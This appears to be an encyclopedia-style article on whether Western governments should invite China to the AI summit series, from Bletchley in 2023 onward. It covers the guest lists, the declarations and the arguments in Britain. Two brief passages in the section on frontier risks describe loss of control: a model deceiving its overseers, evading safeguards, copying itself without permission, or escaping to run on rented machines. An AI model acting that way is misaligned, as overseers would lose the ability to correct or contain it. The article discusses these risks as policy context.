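# The Western debate over inviting China to the AI summits

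## The AI summits and the dispute over a seat for China

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government or their ministers attend, along with AI company executives, academics and campaigners. Each summit so far has ended with a written declaration. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, but Britain and its allies were openly wary of Beijing when the series began. Western governments have therefore had to decide for each summit whether China should come and which sessions it should join.

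### Hosts, guest lists and declarations

The summit series has no founding treaty or permanent governing body. In January 2025 the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* described an "improvised sequence of summits" that needed a more formal structure. Eighteen months later, in a follow-up with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, agendas set by each host, and an ad hoc secretariat. Future hosts come forward at the summits, as South Korea and France did at Bletchley. At New Delhi the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and looked ahead to one in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

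The host also decides whom to invite. The British government planned to invite "a small number of countries" and about 100 people to Bletchley, according to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public. Roughly 150 people came. Two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, handled the approaches to other governments. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that South Korea and Britain kept the same list when they co-hosted the second summit. France then drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, and attendance grew. The series has no charter, so no government has a right to attend. Allies who object to an invitation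 can do little more than lobby the host or stay away.

The declarations are statements of intent that no parliament ratifies and no court applies, and a government that ignores one faces embarrassment at most. Their wording also gives governments plenty of discretion. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories undertook to build policies on AI risk while "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches would differ. The guidelines in the New Delhi text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), are explicitly "voluntary and non-binding".

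According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. No summit has provided one. A government that attends hears how others see the risks, has a say over the wording of any joint statement, and may get a place in later technical work. Most of the dispute over China has been about these softer benefits.

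### Frontier AI and risks that cross borders

The British hosts focused the first summit on frontier AI, which their introduction defined as general-purpose AI that can handle many different kinds of task and whose abilities equal or surpass those of "today's most advanced models". That standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. The countries whose companies work at the frontier can change too. The Bletchley Declaration also covered some narrow systems (AI for a single task) whose capabilities could do comparable harm.

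The hosts singled out the dangers of misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people running it. Ministers at the second summit said loss of control might involve a model deceiving its overseers, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints their statement in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Bias, disinformation and job losses also came up at Bletchley, but the British government thought existing international and domestic processes were a better place to address them.

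The claim that these risks cross borders rests on how easily AI models and the harms they cause can spread. A company in one country can offer a model over the internet to users in a hundred others. A trained model is a set of computer files, which thieves can copy. If the company publishes the files, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall them. Computer and biological viruses also spread across borders, and a system that escaped its operators' control could in principle run on rented machines anywhere. A country with strict rules therefore remains exposed to models that companies build, or criminals use, under laxer rules abroad. The Bletchley signatories, including China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

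People on both sides of the argument over China have accepted that premise. It gives every government a reason to care what the others do about AI, but it does not show that they should all attend the same summit.

### The four summits so far

The table shows China's access to each summit and five parties' positions on the final text. For Seoul, "final text" covers both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement.

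| Summit | Date | Host | China's access | US | Britain | EU | Japan | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Day one, through a vice minister; not on Britain's list for the leaders' session on day two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ministers' session only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
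| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | A vice premier addressed the summit | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Took part; the declaration lists countries and no delegates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain left China off its list for the second day of the Bletchley summit, but China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day (The Japan Times, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis on the University of Southampton's website, also places Wu in closed meetings on the second day.

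China attended the ministers' session at the Seoul summit but did not join the 27 countries and the EU in adopting the ministers' statement, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The positions reversed in Paris, where China and about 60 other countries signed the summit statement while the United States and Britain did not, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. All five parties have backed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and at New Delhi.

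### What "engaging China" can mean

Politicians and analysts use "engaging China" to mean at least five different arrangements. A government can consistently favour one and reject another, and a good deal of confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish them.

A seat at a ministerial session is the mildest form of inclusion. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme provided for representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN at the ministers' session, as well as people from companies and universities. Governments presented their work and discussed an interim scientific report on AI risks. The Japanese delegate, for instance, introduced Japan's new AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their dangers. A Chinese official in that audience could listen and reply, but would learn little that the speakers were not willing to make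 public.

A seat among leaders is harder for China to get. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies at the second day of the Bletchley summit, where they agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The ten countries were the G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that took part, recalled in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that the closed final session discussed how best to draw all countries, "including China", into talks on AI policy. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

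Attending a summit and signing its declaration are separate decisions, as Seoul showed. Signing also commits a country to little when the declaration is not binding. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and the Indian ministry's list has since grown to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. The list includes the United States, Britain and Japan as well as China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, so appearing on it does not imply that the signatories trust one another.

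China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions safety testing only in general terms. Cuéllar wrote that China had joined the Bletchley commitment on testing models before release, but the British record of the session that agreed the testing plan does not include China.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is among the more open forms of shared technical work. Its advisory panel draws on the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. China's 2023 invitation thus led to a lasting place in the scientific work, and it still has a nominee on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Panel members give only technical feedback and do not endorse policy, so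 including a rival causes little political difficulty.

Cooperation between safety institutes is a separate issue. The UK government announced that the network leaders agreed on in Seoul would share information about models, including their "limitations, capabilities and risks", and monitor safety incidents. Knowing where a model is weak can help an attacker as well as a defender. The allied and partner governments formed the network without China.

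In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold direct talks on AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to alert each other to serious AI incidents over a direct line. Unlike a summit, these talks need no host or guest list, and allies do not take part or have a say in whether they happen. A government that thinks a summit is too public or too crowded for serious business with China might still want talks of this kind. Another might fear that the two largest AI powers will settle matters between themselves.

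### The disagreement, and relations with China in 2023

The central disagreement is over whether governments should include China in talks on the dangers of AI from the start, or settle their own position first and approach Beijing later, if at all. Supporters of inclusion argue that rules for frontier AI will fail if they leave out one of the few countries able to build it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Those who want to start with allies argue that the Chinese government is part of the danger, and that a seat would give it standing, information and influence over the text. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023),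 a comment published by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, quotes both of them. Many officials have taken positions in between, supporting some forms of access for China and opposing others.

The argument began when Western relations with China were already strained. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration tightened export controls meant to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips. Britain had already barred the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from its 5G phone network and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. In September 2023 the British press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later.

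No Western government proposed to break off relations, however. The favoured term in Brussels and at the G7 that year was "de-risking", which meant reducing dependence on China for critical goods and guarding sensitive technology while continuing most trade. In its 2023 foreign-policy review, which Chatham House also cites, Britain called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but sought "open, constructive and predictable relations". LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) noted in the week before the summit that relations remained tense despite recent diplomatic outreach by London and Washington. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, pursued both restriction and engagement. Her department wrote and enforced the chip controls, and at Bletchley she shared a stage with Wu and called for "global solutions to global problems".

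## Britain's decision to invite China in 2023

Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. His government at first seemed to rule China out, then said little about the guest list for most of the summer, and in September confirmed that it had invited Beijing. Opposition to the invitation came mainly from Sunak's Conservative Party, where a group of MPs wanted a harder line on China and had just gained a new reason to call for one.

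### "Like-minded countries", June to August

The announcement did not make clear whether China would be invited. In the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government promised a meeting of "key countries", companies and researchers. It added that Sunak would stress to President Biden the importance of "likeminded allies" in building an international framework for AI. The next day, Devlin (2023) reported in The Independent, in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, that Downing Street had spoken only of inviting like-minded countries. This diplomatic phrase for allies and partners with similar political values suggested that China would not be coming.

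Two Conservative committee chairs objected in the same article. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, said China should "absolutely" be there. He compared AI to nuclear power, which also needed strict international rules, and warned that without "total buy-in from the start" the dangers could grow and no border would contain them. Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, also wanted to agree global standards. She added that Britain needed to understand China's AI capabilities and approach better, which is a reason to invite China even if it never changes its behaviour.

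On 26 June Lord Harries, a former bishop of Oxford, asked in the House of Lords whether China had responded to Sunak's initiatives. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a model for monitoring AI. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that China ranked second in the world in AI capabilities and that the government "would not therefore envisage excluding China" from talks on frontier risks (Hansard, 2023). He added that ministers would take account of the dangers and consult Britain's partners. A minister had therefore told Parliament within three weeks of the announcement that China would probably be included, but the press still treated the question as open and the technology department refused to discuss invitations.

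The next prominent call for inclusion came on 18 July from Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic. He told a conference organised by the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, that it was "never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas", according to The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). Blair's own reported remarks that day were about what technology could do for the British state.

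Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons business and trade committee, wrote that China "ought to be" at the summit but that its presence would take military AI off the agenda. In the same article for the technology news site UKTN, *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), he said he did not expect the summit to produce a regulator with enforcement powers, because the US government would not let one give orders to American companies, especially while it feared that China would ignore the rules. He instead proposed a "club of the most advanced AI nations", modelled on the G7 and including China and the technology companies. UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* reports that he considered agreement on such a club the minimum for a successful summit.

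### The spying arrest and the September confirmation

James Cleverly went to Beijing at the end of August, the first visit by a British foreign secretary in five years. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, called the trip "project Kowtow" and said the government's position "smells terribly of appeasement", according to The Independent's *James Cleverly’s China visit is ‘latest stage of project Kowtow’*. China had sanctioned Duncan Smith and eight other British citizens in 2021, according to the House of Lords Library. Press coverage of the AI summit repeated the appeasement charge in October, but Duncan Smith had originally made it about Cleverly's meetings and the government's desire for trade.

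Less than two weeks after the visit, MPs were angry to learn from a newspaper that the parliamentary researcher had been arrested in March. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, made a statement to the Commons on 11 September (Hansard, *Security Update*, 2023). He called China a "systemic challenge" and listed what ministers had done about it. They had barred Huawei from the 5G network and TikTok from government devices, stopped installing Chinese surveillance equipment at sensitive sites, and bought out China's stake in the Sizewell C nuclear plant. He also said that cutting off contact was unrealistic. Several MPs asked why the government would not call China a threat, and one complained that despite the tough talk there were "no consequences". Labour's frontbench speaker wanted a proper strategy against hostile states but agreed that Britain had to engage with China on climate change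 and other global issues.

The choice of word later mattered legally. In an October 2025 debate, recorded in Hansard as *China Spying Case* (2025), Duncan Smith said that a ruling in another case had required prosecutors to show that China was a continuing threat to British interests.

In the days after Dowden's statement, Duncan Smith told the Daily Mail that China should stay away from the AI summit because it was not part of the "free world". HuffPost UK quoted his remark and reported the answer of the foreign secretary, Cleverly, who confirmed on 19 September that Britain had invited China because it could not protect its people from AI's dangers "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". The technology department's written statement of the same day, published by the UK Parliament as *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), set out five objectives for the summit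 and again referred to "key countries" without naming China.

Also on 19 September, an MP asked the department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied four weeks later. In *China: National Security*, Scully (2023) repeated Cleverly's sentence almost word for word and said that inviting China was in the national interest, but he did not describe any assessment.

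A few days after the confirmation, Dowden and Cleverly gave the Financial Times fuller reasons at the UN General Assembly in New York. Dowden said he did not think "we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". He accepted that there would be obvious differences with less liberal governments, but did not think they made talks pointless. Cleverly said China would be active in AI whatever Britain did. Dowden also said ministers were still "working through" the form China's participation would take.

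### The letter and the speech of 26 October

On the morning of 26 October, Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted, though he would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up", as LBC reported. Chatham House suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, given that Washington had just tightened controls on AI chips.

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later that morning. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, spent four sentences on the invitation. He announced that he had invited China, acknowledged that some people would have excluded it, and said there could be no serious strategy "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He said this might not have been the easy thing to do, but it was right. Just before this, he had explained why Britain could not deal with AI alone.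 He then set out his two main aims for the summit, which were a first international statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel nominated by the countries and organisations attending.

Liz Truss's letter appeared on X the same day, after the speech. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* has the longest extracts. Truss told Sunak she was "deeply disturbed" that he would welcome officials of a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She did not think any reasonable person could expect China to keep to a summit agreement, because of its "cavalier attitude to international law", and she asked him to reconsider. In a passage reprinted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), on the trade site Telecoms.com,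 she wrote that the 2020 Huawei decision had been "the correct call" and should have guided the guest list.

Truss and Sunak had disagreed about China before. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Truss had been preparing to label China a threat when she lost office a year earlier, while Sunak preferred the word "challenge". But not all Conservatives who distrusted Beijing sided with her. Bob Seely, a member of the foreign affairs committee who had pressed for a tougher policy, told The Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news". He thought China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but that it would be a mistake to shut the Chinese out "before the conversation has started".

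Labour's complaint was about its own exclusion. In PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, said the government had told the opposition nothing about the summit. The row did Sunak little damage because no party leadership campaigned against the invitation. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill judged afterwards that Sunak appeared "to have ridden out the controversy".

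### The argument for inviting China

Ministers never laid out their case step by step. The speech, the written answer and Camrose's remarks in the Lords amount to something like this:

1. The gravest harms from frontier AI cross borders, so a country cannot protect itself by regulating only its own companies.
2. China is one of the leading developers of AI, so what happens there affects everyone's safety.
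3. China is likelier to act with restraint if it takes part in a summit on those harms than if it is left out.
4. Britain should therefore invite China.

Almost nobody disputed that the risks of AI cross borders. Two days before Sunak's speech, Lord Colville asked whether developers should be banned from making software that impersonates politicians. Camrose replied that he could not see "any pathway to banning these technologies unilaterally", since people could develop them anywhere on earth (Hansard, 2023). Earlier in the same session, Lord Kirkhope, a Conservative, had called cooperation with the United States, China and the EU "vital" because AI is borderless. In *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, published in City A.M., the commentator Alex Petropoulos argued that the British public is only as safe as "the least cautious developer worldwide" allows.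 He gave the example of a model good enough at bioengineering to help someone create a new pathogen.

The second premise was less secure in 2023 than it is now, because Chinese chatbots were behind American ones. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu even on prompts in Chinese (quoted in Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Time). A critic could have replied that American chip controls would keep China behind and make its cooperation unnecessary.

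Petropoulos replied that black-market chips were already reaching China and that developers were learning to use existing chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take only 64 in three years. This suggests that a country short of chips will eventually be able to build any given dangerous model, though later than its rivals, which is enough to support the second premise. It does not show that China would catch up, because the leaders also benefit from better methods.

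Camrose also concluded from these two premises that rival safety regimes would be dangerous. In an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for ‘safety of species’*, published in the week of the summit, he said that a world with a "Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another for everyone else "would not be safe". In June he had told the Lords that the goal was "a single interoperable regulatory and safety regime". "Interoperable" normally means that national rules may differ but must be compatible, for example by recognising each other's tests. The danger of incompatible regimes is that a model could satisfy only the weaker one and still reach users everywhere.

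This is a good argument for common standards, but the summit was never going to produce them. The declaration that China signed at Bletchley left every country free to follow its own approach, so inviting China could at most be a first step towards the arrangement Camrose wanted.

### Whether attendance leads to restraint

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence behind it. In Sunak's version, governments lacked "a shared understanding of the risks" and could not hope to work together without one. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, was more worried about leaving China out. He feared a summit without China might "make things worse", because Beijing could conclude that the West was trying to turn AI into a weapon against it. O'Callaghan (2023) reported his warning in August in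 *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*.

The most developed version of the argument for inviting China came out of a small workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held before the summit without government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim summarised the discussion in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, without claiming that everyone had agreed. Several participants thought the summit might be a brief and unrepeatable chance to include China, because the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and any meeting called by Washington would leave it out by default, and the UN might move too slowly.

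The participants also argued that timing mattered. China was still working out its rules for advanced AI, so its policy had a "plasticity" that it might soon lose. A government is more likely to adopt a framework it sees as partly its own work, and China could hardly see rules drafted before it arrived that way. On this view, an invitation to the second or third summit would be worth much less than one to the first. One participant, the GovAI researcher Fynn Heide, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. The post cited, as a sign of interest, the prominent Chinese academics who had signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

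A year later, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024). He thought events had supported the decision, because China's leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to keep AI under human control. The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy, had also stressed the need for a body to oversee AI safety and had tied the subject to national security.

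Singer's evidence shows that Chinese leaders took the danger more seriously after Bletchley, but not that Bletchley was the reason, since some of the movement began before the summit. President Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in mid-October 2023, and on the day of Sunak's speech several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Official concern is also not the same as restraint, and Singer did not cite any model that a Chinese company had delayed or limited because of what was said at Bletchley. His account casts some doubt on the urgency of GovAI's timing argument, since the Chinese leadership was still deciding how to oversee AI safety in 2024.

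Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted from the start that attendance would bring cooperation. He told Time that Beijing might use safety talks for its own ends, such as buying time to develop its AI. He said American diplomats had tried to separate shared problems like climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, but perceived that China "chronically subordinates" such problems to its contest with the United States. In the same article, Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies.

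Petropoulos also used the nuclear comparison, saying that shutting China out would be like disinviting the Soviets from arms talks. The comparison supports the modest claim that hostile states can cooperate where their interests coincide. But the superpowers signed a treaty with legal obligations, and international inspectors could check many of its members, whereas Bletchley offered neither legal obligations nor inspections.

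China later set up its own AI safety body. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that the body's main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other governments' safety institutes. Supporters of engagement can see this as a channel that did not exist in 2023, while sceptics can answer that China's attendance at meetings has so far led mostly to further discussions.

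The case for the invitation does not require confidence in the third premise. Sunak claimed only that Britain should be "at least trying". If the possible benefit is very large and the drawbacks of giving China a seat are small, even a slight chance of influencing China justifies the offer. Learning more about China's capabilities, as Kearns wanted, would be a further benefit whatever Beijing did afterwards. The case then depends on how serious the drawbacks were. Critics named four kinds, often without distinguishing them.

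### Legitimacy

The moral objection is that a democracy should not raise the standing of a government that uses AI to repress its own people. This was the first point in Truss's letter, and Duncan Smith raised it too in his remark about the "free world". His other objection, that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", concerns how Britain appears to Beijing and would apply even to a government with a better record.

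*China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm, made a similar point with more focus on institutions. It described China as a hostile government with a record of subverting international bodies, and argued that democracies had "little to gain" from involving it. Its objection was to how China would use a seat at the summit.

Ministers did not defend China's record. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote that the conversation had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences", PoliticsHome reported. Dowden made a similar argument in New York. The argument is reasonable, since governments often negotiate with regimes they condemn, but it does not show that inviting China had no downside. Sunak counted China's signature among the summit's achievements, and China probably gained some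 standing from the declaration if its presence added weight to it.

How much standing China gains from an invitation depends on the subject. Singer, who favoured engagement, would have limited it to frontier safety. He noted that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect the state's "core socialist values", and he did not think Britain should work with China on matters like that. A joint statement about bioweapons and loss of control does little to endorse Chinese censorship, but one on how AI should shape public debate would do far more.

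Duncan Smith's position was less absolute than his phrases suggest. In PoliticsHome's *Government Accused Of A "Wishy Washy" Stance On China*, published in September, he said he had no "problem" with engagement but wanted ministers to engage "from a position of strength", by which he meant warning Beijing to stop its interference and taking steps to block it. He was then objecting to an invitation without conditions. The government had attached none in public, although it had written in its foreign-policy review that spring that closer cooperation would "depend on the choices China makes".

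### Compliance

Truss's second point was that China would not keep its word. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, saw some basis for this, telling Time that China used its advanced computer vision work for surveillance at home, "somewhat counter to the values" in international agreements it had signed.

Sunak believed the summit had settled the matter. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 2 November, he recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said "we could never get an agreement with them", and he said both "were wrong". But Truss had predicted that China would not abide by what it signed, not that it would refuse to sign. China had signed only the day before, so it was too early to tell whether she was wrong.

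A better reply is that the Bletchley Declaration required very little. It set no limits on models and provided for no inspections, so Britain gave up nothing in reliance on a Chinese promise. Broken commitments do the most harm when one side has restrained itself because it expected the other to do the same. Truss's objection is therefore weak against a summit that only discusses risks, but much stronger against a later agreement to slow or limit development. Singer recommended that governments fund research into ways to verify one another's safety claims without relying on trust. If such methods work, they would partly answer Truss's objection.

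Air Street Press went further, arguing that the calls for China's involvement illustrated a "lack of seriousness" in the whole project of global AI governance. Garfinkel and Heim, who supported inviting China, wrote that global governance "will likely fail if it does not ultimately include China". But someone who agrees with that and also expects China to cheat has no reason to invite it, and should instead give up on global rules and look for protection elsewhere, perhaps in an agreement among allies.

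### Espionage

Much of the anger in the dispute came from the researcher's arrest, although it had no direct connection with AI. Petropoulos thought the outcry over the invitation was a response to the spying allegations. Their relevance to the summit was seldom explained. One possible worry is that Chinese officials would learn something useful at Bletchley. Another is that hosting them so soon after an alleged operation against Parliament would lead Beijing to think that spying carried no penalty.

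Camrose answered the first in his City A.M. interview. The summit was about AI safety, he said, and "absolutely not" about taking the technology forward, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies". This distinction holds up well when officials discuss why loss of control would be dangerous, since hardly any of that is secret, but it is harder to maintain when they compare tests of particular models, since the results can expose weaknesses. Singer accepted the difficulty and urged Britain to check whether any technical exchange might advance Chinese capabilities. He thought British officials were competent to make that judgement case by case.

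Dowden was well placed to answer the second worry and the Huawei comparison, since he was the minister who had barred Huawei in 2020 and he saw no conflict between that decision and the invitation. A telecoms supplier's equipment stays in a country's infrastructure for years, while a summit delegation leaves after a day or two. Truss's precedent is a reason to keep Chinese companies out of sensitive systems, and Dowden's list in the Commons was meant to show that the government was doing so. MPs who thought the list too short had a fair complaint about counter-intelligence, but keeping a vice minister away from Bletchley would not have remedied it. Scully's failure to describe a security assessment did leave the public with little information for judging the risk.

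### A diluted agenda

Only one attendee at the GovAI workshop objected to Britain inviting China, arguing that its participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim set out three ways this might happen: other governments and organisations might be less keen to come, those who did come would disagree more, and people might avoid certain subjects with Chinese officials in the room.

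Jones had already predicted that military AI would disappear from the agenda if China attended, because of tension between Washington and Beijing and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy. He considered this a small loss, since a discussion of military AI without China would "probably be inconclusive". Air Street Press was more concerned that the democracies, which had yet to agree among themselves on many of the issues, would have to negotiate with one another and with a hostile government at the same time.

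Attendance at the summit gives a rough test of the fear that inviting China would keep other guests away. In late October Chatham House noted that several G7 leaders were expected to miss the summit, and Davies-Jones had heard from contacts in the technology industry that foreign delegations were slow to commit. She said the government had told the delegations too little about the event, and did not mention China. The American vice-president, the president of the European Commission and the heads of the main AI companies all came, so the invitation did not keep away the guests Sunak most needed, though it may have deterred others.

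The other two drawbacks are harder to measure, since nobody can observe the conversation that would have taken place without China. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings would partly make up for them, and advised the government to ask other likely participants for their views. The British government adopted a version of the side meetings when it planned a second day with fewer countries. That day produced the agreement on testing new models, which Sunak credited in his closing speech to "like-minded governments and AI companies".

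## Allied reservations and China's limited place at Bletchley and Seoul

The smaller second day also gave Britain a way to include China without upsetting its allies. Press reports in the summer of 2023 suggested that some of Britain's closest partners did not want China at Bletchley, so ministers invited it to only some of the sessions. South Korea and Britain repeated the arrangement in Seoul six months later.

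### Reported resistance in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo

In August 2023 POLITICO reported that Britain was considering involving China despite resistance from the United States, the EU and Japan. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies* summarises the story in three sentences, without names, quotations or reasons. POLITICO also reported that American and EU officials would have preferred China to stay away, while a White House spokesperson said the United States was "fine" with its attendance. These reports are compatible, since a government can prefer that a rival stay away and still decide not to object.

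The American reservations are the most credible because they fit US policy elsewhere. Henshall wrote in Time that the US government favoured keeping advanced AI for its allies, using export controls against rivals and coordinating with a smaller group through forums such as the G7. This is close to an allies-first approach, in which democracies settle AI rules among themselves before they negotiate with China. Robert Trager told the magazine that many in the US government hoped export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, and that there were "real reasons to question that". Officials with that hope had little reason to want a Chinese vice minister at Bletchley.

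Washington may also have had a concern unrelated to China. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the United States as unwilling to cede much leadership on AI even to Britain. President Biden issued a wide-ranging executive order on AI two days before the summit, and some newspapers thought he had upstaged Sunak. American lack of enthusiasm for the summit is therefore not good evidence of an objection to China's participation.

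Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Sunak had "presumably" secured American consent to the invitation. This informed guess was consistent with the American delegation's conduct, since Vice-President Kamala Harris came and Raimondo appeared alongside Wu.

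The evidence for resistance in Brussels is POLITICO's reporting. Any objections did not stop Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, from attending or the EU from signing the declaration.

The claim about Tokyo has the least support. It appears in the summary of POLITICO's August story, but the Japanese government's accounts of the summit do not mention any objection. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the participating governments without comment. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes Japan as an active participant in all four summits. Governments seldom publish their complaints about another host's guest list, so this omission does not rule out a private protest. But there is too little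 evidence to show who in Tokyo objected, how strongly, or why.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) called the choice between inviting China and holding a more exclusive gathering of the G7 and other liberal democracies "the biggest decision facing UK officials", and noted that each option had an obvious drawback. Japan was already running the more exclusive alternative.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

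The G7 began its own work on AI rules in May 2023, at a summit in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency. The Hiroshima AI Process covered advanced general-purpose models, much the same subject as the Bletchley summit, but China had no part in it because it is not a G7 member. The seven governments and the EU could argue about what rules to ask companies to follow without first deciding whether China should help write them.

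On 30 October 2023 (Embassy of Japan in the UK, *G7 Hiroshima Summit and Related Meetings*, 2023), before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders issued a statement and published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code's measures include testing models for serious risks before and after release, publishing what the models can and cannot safely do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model files from theft. The Bletchley Declaration, issued two days later, gave developers far less guidance. It affirmed their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities (text on the UK government website).

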